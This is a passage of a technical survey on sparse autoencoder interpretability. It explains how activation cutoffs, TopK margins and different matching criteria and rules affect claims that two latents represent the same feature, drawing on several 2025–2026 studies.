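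Selecting the top k latents after pooling gives every text a set of the same size. Shaheen and Mendelson, for example, keep the ten latents with the highest averages. If a text has only three strong latents, the other seven in its set are weak, and which weak latents are included depends on small differences in strength.

### How far the settings change the selection

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much such choices matter. They looked for latents that react to changes in a prompt, such as an irrelevant sentence added before it. For each prompt and kind of change, they averaged the effects of 15 variants in five groups. They kept latents whose activation changed in at least 80% of the groups, with at least 80% of those changes in the same direction, and then selected up to 20 with the largest changes. They then varied one setting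 at a time on a sample of prompts.

| Setting | Mean number of latents selected | Jaccard overlap with the original selection |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 13.2 | 1.00 |
| Activation changes in at least 60% of groups | 13.8 | 0.90 |
| At least 60% of changes in the same direction | 17.4 | 0.61 |
| At most 10 latents | 8.6 | 0.75 |
| At most 50 latents | 17.5 | 0.89 |

The sets in the last two rows differ from the original only in size, because a new limit shortens or extends the same ranked list. In the third row, relaxing the rule on direction admits new latents, some of which probably replace old ones because the limit of 20 still applies.

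None of this affected the main result. Mei and Ma ranked six kinds of prompt change by how strongly the selected latents reacted, and the ranking correlated at 1.00 with the original under every setting in the table. When they applied the rules to the 15 variants individually instead of in groups, the selected latents had an overlap of only 0.70 with the original selection, but the correlation was still 0.99. Their conclusion about kinds of change is therefore much more reliable than any claim about which particular latents react.

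### Why overlap can rise or fall

A stricter cutoff leaves fewer active latents, but it can raise or lower the overlap between two active sets. Suppose two texts have the following activations.

| Latent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text X | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Text Y | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Raising the cutoff then has these effects:

| Cutoff | Active in X | Active in Y | Jaccard overlap |
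|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 2.75 | 1 | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 3.5 | 1 | none | 0/1 = 0.00 |

A latent is in both sets if the smaller of its two activations exceeds the cutoff $t$, and in at least one set if the larger does. The Jaccard overlap is therefore

$$J(t)=\frac{\text{number of latents with } \min(x_i,y_i)>t}{\text{number of latents with } \max(x_i,y_i)>t}$$

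Neither count can increase as $t$ rises, so the change in the ratio depends on which count falls proportionally faster. Raising the cutoff from 0 to 0.5 removes latents 4, 5 and 6, each active in only one text, so the union shrinks and the ratio rises. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 removes latent 3 from both texts and latent 2 from Y alone, so the ratio falls. A higher cutoff will tend to raise the ratio if weak activations are mostly noise that differs between texts, and to lower it if the texts share many weak latents but differ in their strongest ones. Readers can't distinguish these cases if the analyst reports only one cutoff.

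### Models with different activation scales

A fixed cutoff is also stricter in some models than in others. Suppose one model's activation vectors are ten times as long as another's, and both models have equally accurate SAEs with decoder directions of length one. The first model's latent activations will then be about ten times as large, so a cutoff of 0.5 in the second model corresponds to about 5 in the first. Using 0.5 for both would select latents more loosely in the first model.

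The size of activation changes can differ widely between SAEs. Across 27 SAEs from eight language models, Mei and Ma found that the activations of the selected latents changed by 108 on average when the prompt changed. In one SAE for the small model Pythia-70M, the averages for three of the kinds of prompt change were between 0.3 and 8.3. Part of this gap may reflect how strongly the models react, but a cutoff of 1 would clearly have a different effect in the two cases. The SAEs also differ in how they scale their inputs. Those for Mistral 7B rescale every activation vector to the same length, while those for Gemma 2 2B do not rescale at all.

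One remedy is to divide each latent's activations by their typical size. Mei and Ma repeated their analysis after dividing by the root mean square over 1,000 unmodified prompts. At every cutoff they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1 on the new scale, the ranking of the six kinds of prompt change had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking. However, this rescaling gives rare latents much more weight. A latent that fires on only one of the 1,000 prompts has a rescaled activation of about 32 on that prompt, while a latent that is equally strong on every prompt has a value of 1.

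### The margin

Some latents are far above or below the cutoff, while others could cross it after a tiny change. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) calls a latent's signed distance from the cutoff its margin, which is positive for active latents and negative for inactive ones. In the table, $p_i$ is the latent's pre-activation and $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest at the token.

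| Selection rule | Margin of latent $i$ |
|---|---|
| ReLU | $p_i$ |
| JumpReLU | $p_i-\theta_i$ |
| TopK, active latent | $p_i-\max(p_{(k+1)},0)$ |
| TopK, inactive latent | $p_i-\max(p_{(k)},0)$ |

The zeros in the last two rows are there because Li's TopK SAEs select only positive pre-activations.

Suppose $k = 2$ and four latents have pre-activations of 3.0, 0.9, 0.8 and −1.0. Their margins are 2.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −1.9. If the third pre-activation rises by just 0.2, the third latent becomes active and its activation jumps from 0 to 1.0, while the second drops out and its activation falls from 0.9 to 0. Under ReLU, the same change would raise the third activation from 0.8 to 1.0 and leave the active set unchanged.

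Li tested how often changing one active latent in a layer changes which latents are active in the next layer. The test used five pairs of publicly available TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. The SAEs in each pair read successive layers, with 16 or 32 active latents per token. Setting one active latent in the earlier layer to zero and running the model on to the next layer changed the set of active latents there in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing the latent's activation by a tenth still changed the set in 19% to 25% of cases.

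The selection changes easily because the margins are small. The inactive latent closest to the cutoff typically had a margin between −0.018 and −0.008. Where the selection changed, the latents that crossed the cutoff accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations.

In a pair of ReLU SAEs, by contrast, at least one latent crossed zero in 69% of cases. The latents that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change, because a ReLU latent's activation is near zero just before and just after it crosses. A count of active latents would show many changes in both kinds of SAE, but nearly all of those in the ReLU pair were trivial.

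Even in the TopK SAEs, a change in the active set can overstate the change in the model. Li multiplied the change in each entering or leaving latent by its decoder direction and summed the results. The sum was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the model's activation vector, and a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancelled the excess. In a test of subject-verb agreement, the entering latents accounted for only 8% of the effect on the model's output. That test covered one task and one pair of SAEs.

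### Why TopK must drop a latent to add one

A TopK active set has exactly $k$ members as long as at least $k$ pre-activations are positive. If $d$ new latents enter, $d$ old ones must leave, and the overlap between the old and new sets is

$$J=\frac{k-d}{k+d}$$

Suppose that a word activates 16 latents and that an added adjective strongly activates three more. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the set could grow to 19, giving an overlap of 16/19 = 0.84. TopK with $k = 16$ would drop the three weakest of the original latents, and the overlap would fall to 13/19 = 0.68. A latent can therefore drop out of a TopK set because other latents became more active, even if its own pre-activation did not change.

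SAEs without this constraint can also lose and gain latents in nearly equal numbers. Mei and Ma, who used only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, compared the latents active at the end of an unchanged phrase before and after a change elsewhere in the prompt. When they put an irrelevant sentence before the phrase, 47% of the original latents stopped firing, 46% of the latents now active were new, and the Jaccard overlap was 0.38. When they added extra punctuation, 19% of the original latents stopped firing, 20% of those now active were new, and the overlap was 0.69. The fixed size of TopK sets therefore can't be the only reason latents drop out, which agrees with what Bolik and colleagues found when they added adjectives to nouns.

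### Attribution graphs from two seeds

The cutoff can also make two SAEs look less alike than they are. Li showed this with attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each latent in one layer influences each latent in the next. These graphs usually include only active latents. Li trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same two layers of Pythia-70M, using different random seeds to set the starting weights, and tried to reconstruct one seed's graph from another's.

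To translate between the seeds, Li wrote each latent's encoder row and decoder direction in one SAE as a combination of a few from the other. Li then restricted the first graph to its active latents and scored how much of it the second graph could reproduce, with 1 meaning a perfect reconstruction. The score was 0.85 when the second graph kept all its latents and 0.47 when it kept only its active ones.

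Most of the loss came from latents just below the cutoff. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. In many cases, the second SAE apparently represented the same influence with latents that were just below the cutoff. Li found nearly the same loss between two runs that had identical starting weights but used the training data in a different order.

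The score also depends on the translation method. On the full graphs, translating with combinations of latents scored 0.57, while pairing each latent with at most one partner scored 0.22. The score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean the two SAEs contain the same individual latents.

### How reliably latents fire on similar texts

If latents often failed to fire on texts similar to those that usually activate them, the active sets of similar texts would overlap little at any cutoff. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably latents fire on similar texts in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, using JumpReLU SAEs trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they collected 15 text snippets on which it fired and had a language model write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new snippets on which it fires.

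Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. It also fell as width increased in seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. Latents with a clear meaning could be unreliable too. In one of the widest SAEs, 82 of the 1,347 tested latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic interpretability test fired on half of the new snippets or fewer.

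Poorly written snippets could also explain why the latents failed to fire, so human judges rated 62 of the snippets on which a latent had failed. They found 79% indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. The failures therefore seem to come mostly from the latents. The averages may be too favourable, because the study excluded rare latents and those that did not fire reliably on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 51% of the latents in the narrower SAEs and 79% in the widest.

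These figures give a rough idea of how much overlap to expect between very similar texts. If each active latent fires again with probability $s$ (its sensitivity) and the two sets are equally large, the Jaccard overlap is about $s/(2-s)$, which gives 0.87 for a sensitivity of 0.93 and 0.75 for 0.86. The estimate is loose because the new snippets were meant to match one latent's examples, not every latent active on them. Still, it suggests that a score of 0.75 in a very wide SAE could be close to the practical maximum.

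At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had more sensitive latents, possibly because letting more latents through makes a narrow miss less likely. Tian and colleagues recorded only whether a latent fired and left activation strength for future work. Measuring how far latents fell below their thresholds on the failed snippets would help separate those that barely missed from those that did not respond at all.

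### Sets or activation strengths

Measures that keep activation strength avoid the extra cutoff. One is the weighted Jaccard overlap:

$$J_w=\frac{\sum_i \min(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_i \max(x_i,y_i)}$$

For the two texts above, the weighted Jaccard similarity is 5.7/8.8 = 0.65. The numerator adds up the size of the intersection over all possible cutoffs, and the denominator does the same for the union, so the result does not depend on choosing a particular cutoff. Cosine similarity is another option and gives 0.98, mainly because latent 1 is strong in both texts.

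These weighted measures are also less sensitive to latents near the cutoff. In an ordinary active set, the weakest latent counts as much as the strongest. In the TopK SAEs that Li studied, the cutoff was only 6% to 15% of the largest pre-activation at the same token, so a latent that just enters the set adds little to a weighted score. The score still changes abruptly, because the latent's activation jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff. Only a comparison of the pre-activations themselves would avoid this jump.

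Using activation strength, however, brings back the problem of scale, this time between latents. One latent with activations in the hundreds can outweigh all the others, even if it is uninformative. The measures can also give different results for the same pair of texts. If every activation in one text is twice as large as in the other, the active sets are identical and the cosine similarity is 1, but the weighted Jaccard overlap is 0.5.

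Sets are still better for finding which latents two texts share, because a list of latents is easy to inspect and to test against shuffled labels. Balcells and colleagues used both approaches to compare latents across layers. Jaccard overlap measured how often two latents fired together, and a correlation measured how closely their strengths agreed. They warn that similarities may be spurious if two latents fire together fewer than about ten times. A high cutoff makes this more likely because it leaves fewer joint firings to count. Recomputing the overlap at several cutoffs doesn't require running the model again, and a result that holds across them is much less likely to depend on latents whose activations are close to the cutoff.

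## When two latents count as the same feature

Latent indices don't correspond across separately trained SAEs, so researchers need a criterion for deciding when two latents count as the same feature. Suvorikova and colleagues name four things a criterion can compare: decoder directions, activation patterns, effects on the model's output, and written explanations. These comparisons can give different answers, so how much two dictionaries appear to share depends partly on the criterion.

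### The candidate criteria

Let latent $j$ belong to one SAE and latent $k$ to another, both at the same site in the same model. Latent $j$ has an encoder row $w_j$, a unit-length decoder direction $d_j$, and an activation $f_j$ that varies by token. $T_j$ is the set of tokens on which latent $j$ is active, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a sample of tokens.

| Criterion | Formula | What it requires |
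|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | $d_j\cdot d_k$ | SAE weights |
| Encoder cosine | $w_j\cdot w_k \,/\, (\lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert w_k\rVert)$ | SAE weights |
| Activation similarity, uncentred | $\mathbb{E}[f_jf_k] \,/\, \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}$ | Activations on a sample of texts |
| Activation similarity, centred | $\mathrm{cov}(f_j,f_k) \,/\, (\sigma_j\sigma_k)$ | Activations on a sample of texts |
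| Jaccard overlap of firing patterns | $\lvert T_j\cap T_k\rvert \,/\, \lvert T_j\cup T_k\rvert$ | Activations and a threshold |
| Effect similarity | $\mathbb{E}[e_j\cdot e_k] \,/\, \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert e_k\rVert^2}$ | Runs of the model with each latent removed |
| Explanation agreement | A rating, for example from 1 to 10 | A written description of each latent |

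Decoder cosine takes the least compute of any criterion, but it does not test whether two latents fire on the same tokens, as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out. Encoder cosine comes closer to testing this, because the encoder row determines which inputs raise a latent's pre-activation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, therefore matched latents once by encoder and once by decoder, and checked which ones had the same partner both times. But whether a latent fires also depends on the bias and the threshold and, under TopK, on the other latents.

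Centred activation similarity is the ordinary Pearson correlation. The uncentred version does not subtract each latent's mean, which makes little difference for rare latents and a large one for frequent latents. Suppose two binary latents fire independently, each on a share $p$ of tokens. Their centred similarity is zero, but their uncentred similarity is $p$, which is 0.002 for latents active on 0.2% of tokens and 0.5 for latents active on half of them.

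Both versions should include tokens on which only one latent fires. *SharedSAE* (2026), which fits one dictionary to several language models, keeps these tokens because they are real disagreements. For example, two latents might each fire on 100 tokens at about the same strength, but fire together on only 10. Their uncentred similarity is close to 1 on those 10 tokens, but about 0.1 over all tokens.

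Here the Jaccard overlap compares the sets of tokens on which two latents fire, rather than the sets of latents that fire on two texts. Balcells and colleagues computed it with a cutoff at 20% of each latent's maximum activation. They also measured how often each latent fires when the other does, which can show that one latent fires only on tokens where the other also fires.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) describes each latent by the model's activation vectors at the tokens where the latent fires most strongly, then measures the distance between two latents' sets of vectors. Two latents can therefore count as the same feature without firing on exactly the same tokens. In the paper's tests, this method matched latents across layers more accurately than decoder directions or a language model's judgement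 did.

Effect similarity needs one more definition. Let $F$ be the part of the model that turns the activation vector $a$ into an output, such as the scores for possible next tokens. Removing latent $j$ then changes the output by

$$e_j = F(a-f_jd_j)-F(a)$$

Two latents have high effect similarity if removing either one changes the output in the same way on the same inputs.

### Direction and activation can disagree completely

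Suvorikova and colleagues proved that decoder cosine and activation similarity do not constrain each other, even in SAEs that reconstruct every activation vector perfectly. Their proof constructs examples of both extremes.

They construct an example in which two latents have the same direction but never fire together. Every activation vector is $z\,g$, where $g$ is a fixed direction and $z$ is a positive number that varies. One latent fires when $z$ is at most 2, and the other fires when $z$ is above 2. Both have decoder direction $g$, and each has activation $z$ when it fires. An input with $z = 1.5$ activates only the first latent, an input with $z = 3$ activates only the second, and both inputs are reconstructed exactly. The two latents have a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0.

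No standard encoder could produce the first of these latents, because its pre-activation would have to rise until $z$ reaches 2 and then drop. But an ordinary ReLU SAE can reach the same extreme if the inputs also vary in a second direction. Suppose $g$ represents plural nouns and a perpendicular direction $u$ represents the language. Activation vectors are $zg+5u$ in French and $zg-5u$ in English, with $z$ between 0 and 10.

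| Latent | Encoder row | Bias | Activation in French | Activation in English | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French plural | $g+u$ | −5 | $z$ | 0 | $g$ |
| English plural | $g-u$ | −5 | 0 | $z$ | $g$ |

Two more latents can reconstruct the language part. The plural latents never fire together, but they add the same direction, so their decoder cosine is 1 and doesn't distinguish them. Their encoder rows are perpendicular, so encoder cosine does distinguish them.

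Suvorikova and colleagues construct the opposite extreme, in which every activation vector is $z(g_1+g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ perpendicular. One latent adds $z g_1$ and the other adds $z g_2$. They always fire at the same strength, so their activation similarity is 1, but their decoder cosine is 0. Training for sparsity works against this arrangement, because a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions could replace both.

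Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder cosine and activation similarity were closely related (R² = 0.87). For these SAEs, a high decoder cosine was therefore a good sign of similar activations.

Similarity in decoder directions is less closely tied to similarity in activations in other experiments. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained several SAE designs from different seeds on vision and language models. One design, based on matching pursuit, had decoder directions that agreed well between seeds but activations that agreed much less. ReLU and TopK SAEs agreed more on activations and less on directions than the matching-pursuit design. The ranking of designs by consistency therefore depends on whether directions or activations are compared.

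The encoder explains part of the disagreement. In one experiment on artificial data, Choi and colleagues found that a ReLU SAE recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.98, but its activations had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. When they kept the learned directions and optimised the activations separately for each input, the correlation rose to 0.975. A TopK SAE can fail more severely. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), it may learn a direction that closely matches a target while the encoder almost never selects that latent, because another latent is usually selected instead.

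Choi and colleagues also give an example where a moderate decoder cosine is misleading. Five latents from their own method each had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with a single ReLU latent for beer bottles, so a cutoff of 0.7 would count each of them as the same feature as that latent. But the five responded to more specific things, such as bottle necks, bubbles or beer in glasses, and the Jaccard overlaps between the images that activated them were only 0.36 to 0.57.

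### How direction and activation combine into an effect

Suvorikova and colleagues also derived a formula that relates effect similarity to activation similarity. It uses the Jacobian $J$ of $F$, a matrix that gives the change in each output number per unit change in each activation number. If removing a latent is a small enough change, its effect is approximately linear:

$$e_j \approx -f_j\,Jd_j$$

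If $J$ is also the same for every input, the similarity of these linearised effects splits into two factors:

$$s^{\text{lin}}_{jk}=\rho_{jk}\cdot\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k)$$

The first factor, $\rho_{jk}$, is the uncentred activation similarity. The second is the cosine between the two directions after $J$ transforms them. For example, two latents with an activation similarity of 0.8 and a transformed cosine of 0.5 have an effect similarity of 0.4. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the effect similarity cannot exceed the activation similarity.

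The formula does not include the ordinary decoder cosine, which can differ greatly from the transformed one. Suppose activation vectors have two coordinates and the rest of the model uses only their sum. The perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have identical effects. If the rest of the model instead uses only the second coordinate, the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have opposite effects, even though their decoder cosine is 0.98.

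Real language models don't fully meet either assumption. Removing a strongly active latent is not a small change, and $J$ varies between inputs because later layers are nonlinear. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the error from the linear approximation, and this bound rises with the curvature of $F$ and the size of the activations. For a varying $J$, they replace the upper bound $\rho_{jk}$ with a version weighted towards inputs on which the directions have large effects. Their experiments compare latents by activation similarity, so we don't yet know how closely the factorisation holds in a trained model.

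Without either assumption, two latents that never fire together still have an effect similarity of exactly zero, because removing an inactive latent changes nothing. The French and English plural latents therefore have an effect similarity of zero, even though adding either direction to the activations by hand would have the same effect on any given input.

### Removing matched latents in vision models

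Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared effects directly in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn an image into a set of vectors, most of them for small patches of the image. In each of three main settings, Li trained five ReLU SAEs from different seeds and sampled 128 latents from each. Li then paired each sampled latent with its one-to-one match by decoder cosine in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

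For each pair, Li removed the first latent's contribution from every vector at the chosen layer, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change $\delta$ in the final output. Removing the matched latent gave a second change, $\delta'$. The output error compares the two over 500 images that were not in the SAEs' training data:

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

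A pair passes if the error $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A match whose effect has the right direction but half the strength only just passes. Expanding the square gives $\epsilon = 1+R^2-2Rs$, where $R$ is the size of the second effect relative to the first and $s$ is the effect similarity. For a given $s$, the lowest possible error is $1-s^2$, so only pairs with an effect similarity of at least 0.87 can pass.

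Li called a match strong if its decoder cosine and encoder cosine both exceeded 0.7. The last row of the table shows the setting in which Li developed the test. Its figure for strong matches comes from subtracting the three passing pairs that were not strong matches from the total of 1,038.

| Setting | Latents per SAE | All matched pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 304 of 512 (59%) |
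| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 (development) | 6,144 | 1,038 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,035 of 1,301 (80%) |

In the three main settings, every pair that passed was a strong match, but 41% of strong matches at layer 6 failed. High cosines were therefore necessary in practice but not sufficient. Several controls suggest that pairs are unlikely to pass by accident. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and neither did any of 4,608 pairs with shuffled matches. Li also moved the encoder rows of trained SAEs to different latents while leaving the decoder directions in place. All 640 pairs tested in each setting then failed, despite having a decoder cosine of 1.

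In DINOv2, the share rose from 12% at layer 6 to 70% at layer 11, but the SAEs at layer 11 also had half as many latents as those at layer 6. At equal width, the share rose from 12% to 41%. Even this smaller increase may not be due to depth alone, because the SAEs at layer 6 were very dense, with 552 active latents per vector, and a change made there passes through more layers before it reaches the output. Two layers are also too few to establish a trend.

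Limiting each latent to one partner caused few of the failures. At layer 6, a weighted combination of latents from the second SAE passed for 345 pairs, compared with 304 for the single match.

Li also asked whether the result is predictable without running the later layers. At the layer where the latents are removed, the error between their contributions is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the uncentred activation similarity and $r$ the ratio of the second latent's activation strength to the first's. Even at the most favourable $r$, this error is at most 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. A decoder cosine of 0.7, a common cutoff for a shared latent, is too low for this even if the two latents fire identically.

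A rule that predicted a pass when this error was at most 0.25 was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule that used only the cosines, with a fitted cutoff of 0.96 for the decoder cosine, was wrong for 57 to 86. Li added the error rule after seeing the main results, but it also did better than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of latents. It does not fully replace measuring the output, because one pair had an error of 0.18 at the edited layer but an output error of 0.45 that persisted on new images.

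The study covers two vision models and one SAE design, so the shares may be quite different for language models. The order of the shares did not depend on the exact tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1 instead of 0.25, 7.5% of pairs passed at layer 6 and 61% passed in the narrower SAEs at layer 11.

### Whether matched latents have similar explanations

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents with similar directions also receive similar descriptions. They matched the latents of two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M one to one and grouped the pairs by decoder cosine. A language model described each latent separately, and a language model then rated how similar the descriptions in each pair were. Each rating in the table is an average over 20 sampled pairs.

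| Decoder cosine | Mean rating, out of 10 | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 1.7 | 0.2% |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 2.2 | 1.9% |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 3.3 | 6.0% |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 4.1 | 8.7% |
| 0.58 to 1 | 8.3 | 83.3% |

The relationship is clear, but the last group contains 83% of all pairs and ranges from moderate similarity to identity. The table therefore doesn't show whether explanations for pairs at 0.6 agree as well as those for pairs at 0.95. *Position* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that high decoder cosine reliably indicates functionally equivalent latents. Song and colleagues are more cautious in the 2026 version, calling explanation similarity a partial proxy for usefulness in tasks such as steering.

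Explanations can also differ when latents behave almost identically. Balcells and colleagues found a pair in adjacent layers whose activations correlated at 0.98. The automatic description of one was about people's names in general, and the other's was about the name "Don". They used such mismatches to find faulty descriptions. In another pair, both descriptions were about words related to seriousness and urgency, but the Jaccard overlap between the latents' firing patterns was only 0.49.

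Similar explanations are weak evidence that two latents are the same feature, because many latents can share one accurate description. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had described by hand. The latents had 235 different descriptions between them, and 82% shared theirs with at least one other latent. The description "plural nouns" applied to 101 latents. According to additional notes, some of these were active in algebra, others in scientific text, and others mainly in certain grammatical positions. By McCann's calculation, knowing a latent's description still leaves about seven candidates on average.

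These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical SAE. The collection combines latents from many layers and two models, and its most common descriptions nearly all concern the number or gender of nouns, pronouns and verbs. A random sample of latents would cover more subjects. But some of the repetition occurs within a single site, where ten latents had the description "she".

A high explanation score does not show that a description distinguishes a latent from similar ones. The usual automatic test asks a language model to predict from the description when the latent will fire, so two latents that fire on the same texts and have the same description get the same score. McCann proposes asking the language model to separate texts that activate one latent from texts that activate only a close neighbour. A description that fits both latents equally well would score about 0.5, the same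 as guessing. McCann has not yet tried this on real SAEs.

Li's study contains a small but direct example of the same weakness. Li named a latent after an object category, such as "dog", if that object covered at least half of the latent's activation. Few latents qualified, but both latents had a name in 30 of the pairs that failed the output test, and the names agreed in 29 of those pairs.

### Choosing a criterion for a claim

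Decoder cosine similarity suits claims that two latents have the same direction. It is the relevant comparison for steering because researchers add a latent's decoder direction to a model's activations at a strength they choose, without using the encoder.

Evidence that two latents detect the same thing should come from activation similarity or the Jaccard overlap of their firing patterns, for instance when a latent is used to flag toxic text. The result always depends on the texts sampled. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs from different seeds for a small model trained on children's stories, and the mean discrepancy between the SAEs' activations was 2.6% greater on stories about family than on stories about animals.

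To show that two latents have the same effect, researchers must intervene on both. Anyone who plans to remove a latent from a model needs this evidence, since the effect depends on when the latent fires as well as on its direction. Testing every pair can be slow. At layer 6 of DINOv2, Li's output test took 1.08 seconds per pair, compared with 0.01 seconds for the comparison at the edited layer. Running the output test only where Li's two prediction rules disagree would cut the tests from 2,560 to between 37 and 68 per setting, but 13 to 27 of the untested pairs would have the wrong result.

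## Matching rules, scores and their chance levels

Comparing two SAEs with 32,768 latents each produces a table of about a billion similarities, one for every pair of latents. A matching rule selects pairs from this table, and a score summarises the selected pairs in one number. The same table can give quite different scores under different rules, and even random dictionaries score above zero.

### Nearest-neighbour matching

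The simplest rule pairs each latent in dictionary A with the most similar latent in dictionary B. With decoder cosine as the criterion, the average over all latents in A is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

$$\text{MMCS}(A\to B)=\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{j}\max_k\; d_j\cdot d'_k$$

Here $n_A$ is the number of latents in A, and $d_j$ and $d'_k$ are unit-length decoder directions from A and B. The shared fraction is the share of latents whose match score reaches a stated cutoff, often 0.7.

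Suppose that each dictionary has two latents with these cosines:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| $a_2$ | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Both latents in A have $b_1$ as their nearest neighbour. Both similarities exceed the 0.7 cutoff, so the shared fraction is 2 out of 2, although nothing in A closely resembles $b_2$. If we start from B instead, both $b_1$ and $b_2$ have $a_1$ as their nearest neighbour, but only $b_1$ passes the cutoff, so the shared fraction is 1 out of 2. We therefore need to state the direction of a nearest-neighbour score, or average the scores from both directions.

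### One-to-one matching

One-to-one matching uses each latent only once and selects the pairing with the highest total similarity. In the example, pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$ gives 0.95 + 0.20 = 1.15. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.90 = 1.50, so one-to-one matching selects the second pairing, even though it leaves out the most similar pair in the table, $a_1$ and $b_1$.

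| Rule | Pairs | Mean similarity | Shared at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, from A | $a_1$–$b_1$, $a_2$–$b_1$ | 0.925 | 2 of 2 |
| Nearest neighbour, from B | $b_1$–$a_1$, $b_2$–$a_1$ | 0.775 | 1 of 2 |
| One-to-one | $a_1$–$b_2$, $a_2$–$b_1$ | 0.75 | 1 of 2 |

Checking every pairing is impossible for real dictionaries, because $n$ latents allow $n!$ pairings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in $O(n^3)$ steps. Paulo and Belrose ran it 36 times to compare every pair among nine SAEs.

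Song and colleagues proposed a score based on this rule in *Position*, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with $n$ latents each, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\,d_j\cdot d'_{\pi(j)}\right|$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. Despite its name, the score averages cosines between decoder directions and doesn't use activations. Song and colleagues took it from independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals in which the sign of a component is arbitrary. That explains the absolute value, but the sign of an SAE latent is not arbitrary, because its activation can't be negative. The French and English latents in the earlier two-dimensional example have directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and PW-MCC would count them as a perfect match.

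The more general definition also covers dictionaries of unequal size. It divides by the size of the smaller dictionary and excludes the larger one's surplus latents from the score. A dictionary of 1,000 latents could therefore score 1 against a dictionary of 10,000, whatever the other 9,000 latents contain.

In dictionaries of equal size, the nearest-neighbour mean is always at least as high as the one-to-one mean, because each latent's best match is at least as similar as its assigned one. The two are usually close. Suvorikova and colleagues computed both for ten pairs of SAEs from five seeds, trained on the same layer of a small language model. The mean decoder cosine was 0.435 with nearest neighbours and 0.408 with one-to-one matching. These SAEs had only 64 latents each, so the gap may differ at ordinary widths.

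Maximising total similarity doesn't always maximise the number of matches that pass a cutoff. Suppose $a_1$ has cosines of 0.72 and 0.69 with $b_1$ and $b_2$, and $a_2$ has cosines of 0.99 and 0.72 with them. The Hungarian algorithm matches $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, because 0.69 + 0.99 is greater than 0.72 + 0.72. Only one of these pairs passes a cutoff of 0.7, while both pairs would pass under the other matching.

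### Requiring the encoder and decoder to agree

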